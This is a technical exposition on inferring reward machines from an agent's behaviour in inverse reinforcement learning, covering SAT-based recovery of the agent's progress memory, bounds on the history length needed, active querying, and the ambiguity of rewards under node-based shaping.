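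The two memories for the three cells both have two nodes, so we can't choose between them by size either. We can choose by making an assumption about the task. Shehab and colleagues optionally require the machine to be non-stuttering, which means that if a label moves it into a node, repeating that label leaves it there. This rules out the alternative, where one M leads from v₀ to v₁ and the next M leads back. The assumption suits tasks in which the time spent on a stage doesn't matter, but would be wrong for a task such as "wait exactly two steps at M".

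Li and colleagues prove, using an example with three equally likely histories, that the smallest memory may not be unique even in principle. The first and third histories share a continuation after which the expert acts differently depending on which history preceded it, so they need different memory states. The second history has no continuation in common with either, so it can share a state with the first or with the third. Both groupings use two states and reproduce the expert exactly, so we cannot choose between them from behaviour. Merging every pair that could share a state would wrongly put the first and third histories together.

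### Finished or trapped

Shehab and colleagues found a case where the smallest machine merges success with failure. Their simulated environment has three coloured blocks and three piles. Each of the 60 arrangements is a state, and each of the nine actions is a choice of which pile to take a block from and which pile to put it on. The agent must build configuration a and then b without passing through a bad configuration, d.

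The true machine has four nodes: one for the start, one for after a, one for a finished task and one for being trapped after d. Once the task is finished, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step forever. If it passes through d, it receives 0.2 immediately and nothing afterwards. The agent can't leave either of the last two nodes, and its actions there don't affect its reward. A soft-optimal agent therefore chooses uniformly among the nine actions in both nodes.

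With histories of up to eight labels and a limit of three nodes, the method found a single memory, up to renaming of nodes, which merged the finished and trapped nodes. With a limit of four nodes, it found more than 1,000 compatible memories, despite 24,763 negative examples. The fourth node isn't needed to explain the behaviour, so the data barely constrain its transitions. For instance, a four-node memory could move from "finished" to "trapped" on some label without changing the agent's actions.

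The merged node can't record whether the task succeeded, but rewards depend on the label, so entering it on b can give a different reward from entering it on d. At a discount factor of 0.9, which Shehab and colleagues used, receiving 1 per step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, counting the reward for the completing move as the first. A three-node machine can give 10 on completion, 0.2 for d and nothing afterwards. Its soft-optimal agent makes the same choices as the original agent, even in an environment where the blocks move differently.

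The equivalence depends on the discount factor and on the episode never ending. At a discount factor of 0.5, finishing is worth 2 under the true machine but still 10 under the merged one, so the merged machine overstates how strongly the agent prefers finishing to the immediate 0.2. It would also mislead an observer who wanted to monitor progress, because it uses the same node whether the robot has finished or ruined the task.

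In later simulations of this task, Shehab and colleagues estimated the policy from 20-step demonstrations. The number of compatible memories fell from 40 with 100 demonstrations to four with 1,000, and was still four with a million. Those four were two distinct memories if we ignore differences in naming. In one, reaching the bad configuration after the first stage leads to the absorbing node, and in the other it leaves the node unchanged. To distinguish them, the observer would have to see the agent pass through the bad configuration and later return to the first-stage configuration. Such histories are rare because the agent acts at random after the bad configuration. More data would eventually distinguish these two memories, but no amount would separate the finished node from the trapped one.

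### Equivalent in one corridor, different in another

Two machines that are policy-equivalent in one environment may not be in another, because the new environment may trigger transitions that the old one never did.

Suppose we lengthen the three cells to four, L, M₁, M₂ and R, and give both middle cells the label M. The agent can now read M several times in a row, so the two memories that were equivalent before come apart. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1 as before, solving for the soft-optimal policies gives these probabilities of stepping right:

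| Cell | Last end touched | Actual machine | Alternative machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | L | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| M₁ | R | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| M₂ | L | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| M₂ | R | 0.46 | 0.33 |

Under the actual machine, the agent still tends to head for the end it didn't touch last, but under the alternative, the last end it touched no longer affects where it heads. The alternative swaps nodes at every step in the middle, so once the agent has touched an end, the node is always v₀ at M₁ and v₁ at M₂, and it adds no information beyond the agent's cell.

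The alternative machine also gives a reward of 0.9 for each step from M₂ to M₁, so as λ approaches zero, its agent steps back and forth between the two middle cells forever. It never completes a patrol, although in the three cells it would have behaved exactly like the original agent.

Choosing different reward values for the alternative memory would not help. The only other values that reproduce the three-cell policy differ by a potential that depends only on the node, and such shaping leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment. The error is therefore in the memory, and an observer who also watched the agent in the longer corridor could detect it, because the agent's choices there would still depend on the last end touched.

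### The least memory needed to imitate

Li and colleagues look for the least memory needed to reproduce a given expert's behaviour, without trying to recover its reward. They group two histories that end in the same observation if the expert acts the same way after both, now and after every continuation that both histories can have. When these groups are consistent with one another, the minimum memory in bits is their entropy given the current observation. The waiting robot needs two bits until it grasps the object, one bit from then until it places the object, and none afterwards. If it will see the slot again before placing the object, it doesn't need to remember the slot in the meantime.

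This measure excludes anything that doesn't affect the expert's actions. In one simulated task, an early probe reveals which of up to 512 hidden masses an object has. The mass changes how the robot's arm moves but never which action the expert chooses, so the required memory during the grasp is zero. The trained policies that met the researchers' sufficiency test stored at most 0.10 bits during the grasp. When a network had to identify the mass, it stored up to 8.71 bits.

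In the three-cell corridor, the agent needs no memory at L or R, because its current cell is the end it touched last. At M it needs about one bit. The actual and alternative machines both supply this bit, so they count as the same memory by Li and colleagues' measure. That measure depends only on which histories are grouped together at each observation. A reward machine also needs a rule for updating its node from labels alone, and the two machines' rules lead to different behaviour in the longer corridor.

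## Recovering the progress memory from a known policy

Suppose the observer knows the history policy exactly for every sequence of up to l labels that the environment can produce, and wants to find the smallest memory consistent with that policy. Shehab and colleagues find this memory by giving the negative examples to a satisfiability (SAT) solver as constraints.

### From behaviour to constraints

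The observer first collects negative examples, which are pairs of label sequences, σ and σ′, that must lead to different nodes because the agent acts differently after them in the same state. Each sequence has at most l labels, and the two can differ in length.

The observer then guesses a number of nodes n and describes the unknown transitions with yes-or-no variables. For nodes i and j and a label k, let

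b(i,k,j) = 1 if label k moves the memory from node i to node j, and 0 otherwise.

Node 1 is the initial node. For these variables to describe a transition function, each label must lead from each node to at most one node (determinism) and at least one node (completeness). So for each node i and label k, exactly one of b(i,k,1), …, b(i,k,n) must equal 1.

To express the negative examples, collect the variables for label k in an n × n matrix B(k), with b(i,k,j) in row i and column j. Let e₁ be the column vector with a 1 in first place and 0 elsewhere, which marks the initial node. Multiplying by the transpose B(k)ᵀ moves the mark along the transition for k. After the sequence σ = k₁, k₂, …, k_t, the vector

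v(σ) = B(k_t)ᵀ ⋯ B(k₂)ᵀ B(k₁)ᵀ e₁

therefore has a 1 at the node the memory has reached. For each negative example, v(σ) and v(σ′) must not have a 1 in the same place.

The observer can also require the memory to be non-stuttering, so that repeating a label leaves the memory state unchanged. This means b(j,k,j) = 1 whenever b(i,k,j) = 1.

The search begins with n = 1 and adds a node whenever the solver reports that no assignment meets all the constraints. A single negative example is enough to rule out n = 1, because every history leads to the only node. The search must succeed by the time n reaches the number of nodes in the agent's own memory, since that memory meets every constraint. (If the observer has required non-stuttering, this holds only if the agent's memory has that property.)

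The problem resembles colouring a graph. Each history is a point, the node assigned to it is its colour, and a negative example joins two points that must have different colours. The colours must also fit a transition function, so two histories with the same colour must still share a colour after the same next label is added to both. The observer therefore cannot colour each history separately.

### The three cells by hand

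In the three-cell example, two nodes and three labels give 12 variables, and requiring the transitions to be deterministic and complete leaves the 64 transition tables mentioned earlier. The agent can start in any cell, and nodes 1 and 2 stand for u₀ and u₁.

When each history has one label, each cell has only one history, so there is nothing to compare. The search therefore stops at a one-node memory, which is wrong.

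Three histories of up to two labels end at M: "M", "L, M" and "R, M". The agent goes right with probability 0.65 after "L, M" and 0.40 after the other two, so "L, M" forms a negative example with each of them and must lead to a different node from both. With only two nodes, L must lead from node 1 to node 2, R must leave node 1 unchanged, and M must either leave both nodes unchanged or swap them. The effects of L and R in node 2 are still open, so eight tables remain.

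The agent acts the same after the three-label history "L, L, M" as after "L, M", so a second L must leave the memory in node 2. It also acts the same after "M, R, M" as after "R, M". If M swaps the nodes, the memory is in node 2 when R occurs, so R must lead from node 2 to node 1. If M leaves the nodes unchanged, the memory is in node 1 when R occurs, and the effect of R in node 2 remains open. Three tables remain across these two cases.

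The four-label history "L, M, R, M" determines the effect of reading R in node 2. Two tables remain possible, the agent's actual memory and the alternative from the previous section in which M swaps the nodes. Longer histories cannot distinguish them.

| Longest history | Negative examples | Two-node memories left | Left if non-stuttering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 label | 0 | 64 | 27 |
| 2 labels | 2 | 8 | 2 |
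| 3 labels | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 labels | 56 | 2 | 1 |

An observer who stopped at two labels could infer a memory that returns to node 1 when the agent bumps into the left wall. This memory would fit all the data so far but fail on the next longer history, so the observer needs to know when longer histories can no longer change the answer.

### How long the histories must be

Shehab and colleagues prove that a length of

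l = |S| × u_max²

is enough, where |S| is the number of environment states and u_max is an upper bound on the number of nodes in the agent's memory. If a memory with at most u_max nodes meets the constraints from all histories up to this length, it also meets those from all longer histories.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a learned memory meets every constraint up to length l but violates a longer one. Then two histories, σ and σ′, end in the same state s and lead to the same learned node, although the agent acts differently in s after σ than after σ′.

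We run the agent's true memory and the learned memory side by side on σ, recording the environment's state, the true node and the learned node after each label. There are at most |S| × u_max × u_max such triples, so if σ is longer than l, some triple must occur twice. We then delete the labels after that triple's first occurrence, up to and including the label at its second occurrence.

The environment can still produce the shortened history, because its possible next states depend only on the current state, which is the same at both ends of the cut. Each memory is also in the same node at both ends, so after the cut it visits the same nodes as it did in the original history. The shortened history therefore ends in the same triple as σ. We can delete such cycles until at most l labels remain, then do the same to σ′.

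Both shortened histories still end in s and lead to the same true nodes as σ and σ′. The agent therefore acts differently after one than after the other, which makes them a negative example. But both histories lead to the same learned node, so the learned memory violates a constraint from histories of length at most l, which contradicts the assumption.

The deletion must consider both memories. Consider the wrong table that survived three labels in the three cells, where M leaves the nodes unchanged and R leaves node 2 unchanged. The history "M, L, M, R, M" exposes the error: the agent acts as it does after "M", but the learned memory ends in node 2, as it does after "L, M". If we recorded only the cell and the true node, the first and last visits to M would look the same. Deleting everything between them would leave only "M", after which the learned memory is in node 1, so the shortened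 history would no longer expose the error. If we also record the learned node, all five triples are different and nothing is deleted.

For the three cells, the bound is 3 × 2² = 12, although four labels were enough. The bound counts every possible triple, but the agent may be able to produce far fewer. With the wrong table just described, it can produce only six.

### What the theorem guarantees

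The theorem covers the whole procedure, including the later step that attaches rewards to the memory. If the observer knows the history policy exactly to a depth of at least |S| × u_max², the resulting reward machine is policy-equivalent to the agent's in the given environment. The agent's rewards must also come from a reward machine of size at most u_max, and the observer must know u_max and each state's label.

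Several memories may meet the constraints even at full depth. By the theorem, each can reproduce the agent's behaviour in this environment, and the procedure returns whichever one the solver finds. In the three-cell example, it could return the memory that fails in the longer corridor.

To build a policy on the learned augmented states, the procedure gives each pair of state and node the action probabilities from any history that leads there. Any two histories that lead to the same pair must have the same action probabilities, because otherwise they would be a negative example and the solver would have put them in different nodes. The cycle-deletion argument extends this result to histories of any length.

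The proof assumes that some set of reward values, one for each node and label, makes this policy soft-optimal. In an appendix on mice in a maze, Shehab and colleagues acknowledge that such values need not exist for an arbitrary policy on the augmented states. They do exist for the agent's own memory, since its rewards have that form, but they may not exist for a different memory that reproduces the same behaviour. The proof therefore establishes that the memory fits the policy without establishing that the rewards exist.

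The guarantee also doesn't cover computing time. The number of histories in the three cells doubles with each step, from 24 of length 4 to 6,144 of length 12. At that rate, there would be about 10⁷⁷ histories of length 256, the bound for the first task below.

In practice, an observer can often stop much earlier by listing all the solutions. Each time the solver finds one, the observer adds a constraint that excludes it and runs the solver again. Since the agent's memory always meets the original constraints, it must be on the list if the search allows enough nodes. If every solution on the list predicts the same history policy, the observer can use any of them.

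An observer who finds a single solution of a given size has confirmed it only if the agent's memory needs no more nodes than that. With one-label histories, for example, the one-node memory for the three cells is wrong even though it is the only solution of its size.

### Patrols and hallways

The patrol task takes place on a 4 × 4 grid divided into rooms A, B, C and D. The agent moves in the four compass directions, occasionally slips into a neighbouring cell, and must visit the rooms in order. All cells in a room have the same label. With four nodes and four labels, there are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible transition tables, too many to check by hand.

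The theorem's bound on history length is 16 × 4² = 256 labels, but histories of up to six labels were enough to leave only the six renamings described in the previous section.

Shehab and colleagues ran this task with and without the non-stuttering constraint. If repeated labels change nothing, "A, A, B" and "A, B" must lead to the same node, so the observer can drop immediate repeats from each history and keep one copy of each resulting pair. In the three cells, this reduces the 56 negative examples at four labels to 20. In the patrol, it reduced them from 168,341 to 7,264. The solver's running time fell from 6.97 to 0.81 seconds. The time needed to write the constraints for the solver fell by even more, which made the whole procedure orders of magnitude faster.

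| Task | States | Nodes | Bound on length | Length used | Negative examples | Solver time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol, repeats allowed to matter | 16 | 4 | 256 | 6 | 168,341 | 6.97 |
| Patrol, non-stuttering | 16 | 4 | 256 | 6 | 7,264 | 0.81 |
| Patrol with hallway, non-stuttering | 9 | 4 | 144 | 9 | 241,435 | 2.86 |
| Stacking blocks, non-stuttering | 60 | 3 | 540 | 9 | 31,656 | 0.56 |

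The hallway version has only nine cells, but the rooms are no longer adjacent. The cells between them are labeled H, which keeps the memory at its current node. The solver again recovered the true memory up to renaming, this time from histories of up to nine labels.

The observer needs longer histories because the agent takes more steps to get through the stages. The agent previously needed only "A, B, C" to reach the last node, but now it needs at least "A, H, B, H, C". To identify where a label leads from a node, the observer needs a history that reaches the node, includes the label and then continues to a state where the possible resulting nodes imply different actions. Hallway cells make each of these parts longer.

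The theorem's bound moves in the opposite direction, from 256 to 144, because the hallway grid has fewer cells. The bound is therefore a poor guide to how much data a particular task needs. The distance between where progress changes and where it affects the agent's choices is a better guide.

The stacking task uses the blocks from the previous section, but the robot must build configurations a, b and c in order. No configuration is forbidden, so the robot can't become trapped. The solver found two memories, which differ only in how they name the two non-initial nodes of a three-node machine.

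Renamings don't make the answer wrong, but they can slow the search, because a solver may explore the same mistake once under each set of names. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which learns a related kind of automaton, adds constraints that fix the order of interchangeable nodes, and finds that they shorten the search for an automaton. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay fix only the initial node, so they get all six versions of the patrol.

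### When the labels are unknown

So far the observer has known which cells belong to room A and which to room B. Shehab and colleagues drop this assumption in their 2026 paper, so the solver must find both the memory and the grouping of cells into labels.

The solver needs a second set of variables for this. Let ℓ(p,s) = 1 if state s has label p, and require exactly one label per state. The transition matrix for a state is then

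T(s) = the logical "or", over all labels p, of [ B(p) and ℓ(p,s) ].

Each state s has exactly one label p with ℓ(p,s) = 1, so T(s) is the matrix of that label. Starting from e₁ and applying these matrices in order along a state trajectory gives the node reached at its end. A negative example is now a pair of state trajectories, and the solver must choose labels and transitions that send the two to different nodes. Fixing the label of one state removes some of the solutions that differ only in label names. The observer needs upper bounds on the number of nodes and the number of labels, but can always use the number of states as the bound on labels.

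For the 16-cell patrol with four labels, the number of combinations rises from 4¹⁶ to 4³¹, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. The sufficient length is still |S| × u_max², by the same proof, because a state determines its label under both the true labelling and the learned one. If the state and both nodes repeat, removing the steps between the two occurrences leaves the rest of both runs unchanged, even if the two labellings disagree on every cell.

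A label affects these constraints only through the transitions it causes. In the three cells, L always leads to one node, R always leads to the other and M does neither, so no two cells can share a label. But if two kinds of cell never change the node and only one of them carries a reward, the constraints allow the same label for both. A one-node machine gives no negative examples, so even a labelling that treats every cell alike meets the constraints. If the next step assigns one reward to each pair of node and label, it can't reproduce an agent's preference for some cells over others.

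The observer can avoid this by giving every state its own label before looking for rewards, but will then have more reward values to find. The 2026 paper infers only the labels and transitions, and leaves finding the rewards to the earlier methods.

Both of its test tasks use a 4 × 4 grid. In the first, a warehouse robot goes back and forth between a pickup cell in one corner and a drop-off cell in the opposite corner, while avoiding a danger zone of four cells. With histories of up to nine states, the solver found 12 solutions, all renamings of the true one. It gave the pickup cell, the drop-off cell and the danger zone one label each, and all the other cells a fourth.

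For the patrol, histories of up to nine states left only the 36 renamings from the previous section. The method also recovered the correct grouping when the rooms had irregular shapes like Tetris pieces.

The data included about 382,000 trajectories and 414 million negative examples, which took 24.76 GB to store. Shehab and colleagues grouped the negative examples by final state and gave the solver a random 5,000 from each group, at most 80,000 in total. Leaving out negative examples removes constraints, which can let in extra solutions but cannot exclude the true one. The only solutions that remained were renamings of the true one, so the sample ruled out everything the full set would have, and more than 99.9% of the negative examples were redundant.

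### Choosing which histories to query

If so few negative examples matter, the observer can save work by looking for them. The 2026 paper uses an active method, in which the observer chooses histories and asks for the agent's action probabilities after each one.

The method starts with all histories up to a modest length and finds many memories and labellings that fit them. It then looks for a pair of longer trajectories for which half of these candidates predict the same final node and half predict different nodes. If the agent acts differently after the two trajectories, this single negative example rules out the half that predicted the same node.

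Each round has six steps:

1. Take a random sample of the remaining candidates.
2. For each one, choose a node at random and search for pairs of trajectories, one state longer than before, that end in the same state and that this candidate sends to the chosen node.
3. Score each pair by counting the sampled candidates that predict the same node and those that predict different nodes, and taking the smaller number.
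4. Query the agent's policy for the highest-scoring pairs, up to a budget of 250 in the experiments.
5. Add every pair after which the agent acts differently as a negative example, and run the solver again.
6. Stop if only renamings of one solution remain. Otherwise, increase the length by one and repeat.

A query rules out some candidates if the agent acts differently, but none if it acts the same, because different nodes can lead to the same action probabilities. The method is therefore slower than binary search, where either answer removes half the possibilities.

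Shehab and colleagues motivate the method by observing that many extensions of a history are redundant. But they overstate this when they claim that an extension cannot remove any candidates if it leaves the true memory in the same node. Such an extension can still remove a candidate that moves to a different node. In the three cells, the true memory is in the same node after "L, L, M" as after "L, L", yet "L, L, M" is the history that rules out a return to node 1 on the second L. The algorithm is still sound because it scores pairs by how much the candidates disagree and adds only genuine negative examples.

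In the warehouse task, the search began with histories of up to three states. More than 150,000 candidates fit these histories, and the researchers kept 10,000 of them. With samples of 100 candidates per round, all 15 trials reached the true solution, up to renaming, by history length 12. With samples of 50, the search settled on it by length 18. A baseline that queried random pairs had found no useful constraints by length 20. Using all histories was infeasible in practice beyond length 10.

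The patrol search started at length six, with 6,895 histories and 1,152 candidates. Five perfect halvings would be enough to reduce these candidates to the 36 renamings. With samples of 200 candidates, 29 of 30 trials were down to the 36 renamings by length 13. With samples of 100, 25 of 30 were. The random baseline still had 378 candidates on average at that length, and its results varied far more between trials.

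| Patrol with unknown labels | All histories | Active queries |
|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 states | 13 states |
| Trajectories | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 0.292 million |
| Memory for negative examples | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Time to find negative examples | 27 s | 1,128 s |
| Solver time | 7,159 s | 2,417 s |
| Total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |
| Solutions left | 36 | 36 |

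The times are averages over ten trials. Active querying needed longer histories but reduced storage by a factor of nearly 170. It was only about twice as fast, because the solver spent about 2,350 of its 2,417 seconds on the starting problem at length six and the rest on all the later rounds. Narrowing the candidates faster at the start would therefore help more than better queries.

These experiments assume that the observer can obtain the exact action probabilities after any possible history. That is easy if the agent is a program the observer can run. With an animal, the observer would have to wait for the chosen history to occur, or bring it about, and then repeat it many times to estimate the action probabilities after that one history.

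Other research assumes that the learner has imperfect evidence about each state's label. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), for example, starts from a labelling function with noisy detections. The observer here, by contrast, has to infer the labels entirely from their effects on behaviour.

### Learners that observe rewards

Several methods for learning automata from examples and queries also work for reward machines when the learner can observe the rewards. The best known is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It assumes a teacher who knows the automaton and answers two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks for the automaton's output on a given input sequence. In an equivalence query, the learner asks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher supplies an input sequence on which its output is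 wrong.

L* records the answers in a table and makes more membership queries until the table determines an automaton. It then proposes this automaton and uses any counterexample to extend the table. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of nodes, the number of input symbols and the length of the counterexamples, whereas the number of histories an observer would need to list up to the depth bound can grow exponentially.

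Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, adapted L* to an agent that learns its own reward machine by experimenting. To answer a membership query, the agent tries to produce the requested sequence of observations and records the rewards it receives. It must be able to return to the start, because a failed attempt may leave it in a state from which the sequence is no longer possible. Because the environment is random, repeated attempts succeed with probability one but not with certainty.

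They tested a simplified version of the method on a treasure hunt in which an agent finds a map, obtains equipment or a guide, fetches the treasure and sells it. The agent got stuck on 5% to 25% of its moves. The simplified method learned the correct machine in every trial, after an average of 244 to 341 attempts at membership queries, depending on how often the agent got stuck.

The equivalence query is harder to replace. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) notes that a learner typically cannot ask it in practice and has to approximate it with a finite set of test sequences. Rens and Raskin explain that a complete set of tests exists if the learner knows an upper bound on the number of nodes. The depth bound similarly limits how far an observer of behaviour must look for a counterexample, and it too depends on a known u_max.

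A learner that acts in the environment can also find counterexamples from the rewards it receives. *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses these counterexamples in place of equivalence queries, since a reward that contradicts the current machine shows that the machine is wrong. An observer in IRL doesn't see rewards. To refute a candidate machine, the observer must find two histories that the candidate maps to the same node but after which the agent acts differently in the same state.

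The guarantees of L* do not carry over, partly because both histories must end in the same state. A reward depends only on the node and the next label, so a learner can compare the rewards for that label even when the two histories end in different states. Action probabilities also depend on the state, so an agent at L and an agent at R may act differently just because they are in different places. The observer learns nothing about their nodes until both reach M.

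L* also needs an answer to every query, but a fixed environment can produce only some sequences. Rens and Raskin let the learner fill in arbitrary rewards for impossible sequences, because these rewards never affect how the agent should act. For an observer looking for the smallest memory, arbitrary answers could create distinctions that the behaviour doesn't require. If the observer leaves those answers blank instead, one history may be compatible with each of two others that are incompatible with each other, as in the three-history example in the previous section. Compatibility then no longer sorts histories into distinct groups that a table could turn into nodes, so the SAT solver has to search over the possible groupings.

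Observed rewards can also rule out memories that fit the agent's behaviour. Of the two surviving memories in the three cells, the one where M swaps the nodes is in node 1 after "L, M" and also after "R". If the agent's next label is R, it receives a reward of 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A machine can give only one reward for reading R in node 1, so a learner who sees these rewards can reject this memory. A learner who sees only actions can't, because other reward values on the same memory lead to the same choices.

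The guarantees for reward-observing learners therefore use a stricter standard of correctness than policy-equivalence, because the learned machine must produce the right rewards for every possible label sequence. Icarte et al. (2019), in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, also learn from an agent's own experience, but they treat learning the machine as an optimisation problem. They look for a machine that divides the agent's task into subproblems whose memoryless solutions combine into an optimal policy. The data are again sequences of observations, actions and rewards, so an observer who sees only states and actions cannot use this method.

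Both settings depend on correct labels. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially* (2022) also uses a SAT solver to find the smallest machine, but its constraints come from observed rewards. If the assumed labels are wrong, there may be no machine that fits, and the search can keep adding nodes without finding one. The same can happen when the constraints come from behaviour. If an observer of the three cells gave L and R the same label X, the sequence "X, M" would describe visits to M after either end, which have different action distributions. The constraint would then require "X, M" to lead to two different nodes, which is impossible however many nodes the machine has.

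## Recovering the reward once the progress memory is known

With progress added to the state, a reward can explain behaviour that no state-only reward can, but this does not remove the ambiguity of IRL. Once the observer has a memory, recovering the reward is an ordinary IRL problem on the augmented states, and the reward is as ambiguous there as in any other MDP. Requiring each reward to depend only on the node and the next label removes some of this ambiguity. The remaining ambiguity allows the observer to move reward from one stage of the task to another without changing the agent's behaviour.

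To separate this problem from the earlier ones, we assume that the memory is correct and that the observer knows the agent's policy, the transition probabilities, γ and λ.

### One free value for each augmented state

The product MDP is an MDP, so Cao and colleagues' characterisation of the compatible rewards applies to it directly. Write x for an augmented state (s,u), choose any number v(x) for each one, and let

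f(x,a) = λ log π(a|x) + v(x) − γ Σ P′(x′|x,a) v(x′),

where the sum runs over the next augmented states x′. Setting v to zero gives the log-policy reward. Any other choice adds v(x) to every Q-value in x, so the policy stays the same and v(x) becomes the value of x. Every compatible reward on augmented states and actions has this form for exactly one choice of v.

In the three-cell example, the agent can occupy four augmented states and has two actions in each, so the reward has eight values. The policy supplies four independent numbers, which leaves four of those values free. In the 16-cell patrol, the agent can occupy 48 augmented states, because it is never in a room while the memory is at a node that waits for that room. With four actions in each state, the reward has 192 values, of which 48 remain free. A state-only reward on the same grid would have only 16 free values, one per cell.

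### Using the whole history as the state

If the memory records everything, so that each history h is its own state, the log-policy reward λ log π_h(a|h) makes any history-dependent policy soft-optimal, as long as the policy gives every action positive probability. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the agent wants anything, since an agent that patrols, one that acts from habit and one that picks actions from an arbitrary table of probabilities would all fit perfectly.

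Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise for tasks of fixed length. They study a standard form of IRL that looks for the reward under which the demonstrations are closest to optimal. They prove that if the candidate rewards are the logarithms of a class of policies, this search is equivalent to fitting a policy from that class by maximum likelihood, both for a finite dataset and in the limit of infinite data. The observer would learn exactly what they would from simple imitation, and would have no prediction for any history missing from the data.

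A smaller memory doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a reward on augmented states and actions can still reproduce any policy on those states, as the formula for f shows. A reward machine is more informative about the agent only because it restricts the reward to r(u,l), one number for each node u and label l.

### What the node-and-label form leaves free

Shehab and colleagues impose this form in the last step of their method. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features that encode the node and the next label, then solve for the weights with a method from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers.

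In the three cells, the log-policy reward, which sets v to zero everywhere, violates the restriction. An agent in u₀ can read R by stepping right from M or by bumping into the wall at R. The log-policy reward is −0.91 for the first move and −0.76 for the second, but a reward machine must give the same reward for reading R in u₀ either way. The two are equal only if v is 0.15 higher at (M, u₀) than at (R, u₀). Reading L in u₁ similarly requires v to be 0.24 higher at (M, u₁) than at (L, u₁). These two conditions settle two of the four free values, and the other two can still be anything.

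These two remaining values are an instance of potential shaping. Take any function φ of the node and let

r′(u,l) = r(u,l) + γφ(δᵤ(u,l)) − φ(u).

The current node and the label determine the next node, δᵤ(u,l), so r′, like r, is a function of node and label. It is also a shaped version of r on the product MDP, with a potential that depends only on the node. The 1999 shaping theorem and its soft-optimal counterpart therefore imply that both machines have the same optimal policy.

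Different choices of φ always give different rewards. If a shaping term were zero for every move, φ(u) would equal γ times φ at the next node. Since γ < 1, this can hold at the node where |φ| is largest only if φ is zero everywhere. The reward therefore has at least as many free dimensions as the machine has nodes. One of these dimensions adds a constant to every reward, and the others change the rewards at some stages relative to others.

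*Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) expresses identifiability as a property of a system of linear equations, which gives a general way to count the dimensions of the reward that remain undetermined. It treats soft-optimal agents with a fixed number of steps and lets the observer add prior knowledge as features. The same kind of count works for the three cells without a time limit. There is one equation for each of the eight pairs of augmented state and action, and the ten unknowns are the six rewards and the four values v. The eight equations are independent, so exactly two dimensions remain, and node shaping accounts for both.

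Other environments can leave more of the reward undetermined. Suppose the agent can't stay at L or R by bumping into the wall, and must step back to M whichever action it takes. The policy then carries information about the rewards only at M, where it supplies two numbers, so four of the six reward dimensions stay free. For example, the machine could give 5 more for the step from L to M and 4.5 less for reaching L. Because the agent must take that step after reaching L, the two changes always cancel when γ = 0.9.

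The assumption that reward depends only on the node and label can be tested, because it may fail to fit the policy. In the patrol example, four nodes and four labels give 16 reward values, which can affect behaviour in at most 12 independent ways, while the policy has 144 independent numbers. Finding reward values that reproduce all 144 would strongly support the machine. If none do, then the memory, the labels or the assumption of soft optimality is wrong. The three-cell example is too small for this test, because its six reward values can reproduce any policy on its four augmented states.

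### Two accounts of the same patrol

Let γ = 0.9, φ(u₀) = 0 and φ(u₁) = 1. When the agent reaches L in u₀, the shaping term is 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. It is 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 for each step that stays in u₁, and 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 for the final move to R, which cancels the original reward of 1. The last column of the table uses φ(u₁) = 2 instead.

| Move | Original machine | φ(u₁) = 1 | φ(u₁) = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
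| Reaching L in u₀ | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Reaching M or R in u₀ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaching L or M in u₁ | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Reaching R in u₁ | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose the agent reaches L and then takes the shortest route to R, which is two steps. Discounted to the moment it reaches L, the original machine gives 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. The machine with φ(u₁) = 1 gives 0.9 immediately and −0.1 one step later, for a discounted total of 0.9 − 0.09 = 0.81. If the agent takes longer, the original reward arrives later and is worth less. The shaped machine gives a further −0.1 for each extra step, which lowers its discounted total by the same amount.

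The three machines explain the same policy differently. Under the original machine, the agent's goal is to complete the trip, and it goes to L only because it must. Under the machine with φ(u₁) = 1, its goal is to reach L, and it then hurries to R to end a penalty. With φ(u₁) = 2, finishing the trip gives the agent a reward of −1, but it goes to R anyway so that it can earn 1.8 at L again. Even the sign of the reward for completing the task is therefore not identifiable.

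Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) illustrate the general problem in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that moves from A to B. The agent may like B, or it may dislike A. Node shaping produces the same uncertainty about stages of a task.

If two labels lead from the same node to the same next node, shaping changes both rewards by the same amount, so the observer can still recover the difference between them. For example, if an agent on the patrol is waiting to visit B and dislikes being in C more than being in D, the observer can recover by how much. But the observer can't recover how the agent divides its rewards between reaching B and reaching C afterwards.

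Van der Laan and colleagues point out that the scale of the reward and the randomness of the agent can't be identified separately. Doubling both the rewards and λ gives the same policy, so an observer who doesn't know λ can report the rewards only as multiples of λ.

### Watching the agent in a second environment

The best-known remedy is to watch the same agent under different conditions. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments, or two discount factors, can determine a reward f(s,a) up to a constant. Let the agents have discount factors γ and γ̃ and transition probabilities P and P̃. The condition is that the equation

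w(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′), for all s and a,

holds only if w or w̃ is constant. Each side is the change in reward that a shift in the values would produce. If only constant shifts look the same in both settings, a single reward, apart from a constant, can explain both policies.

The theorem requires both agents to face the same reward on states and actions. A reward machine pays according to the label of the next state, so its reward on augmented states and actions is an average,

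f((s,u),a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) r(u, lab(s′)).

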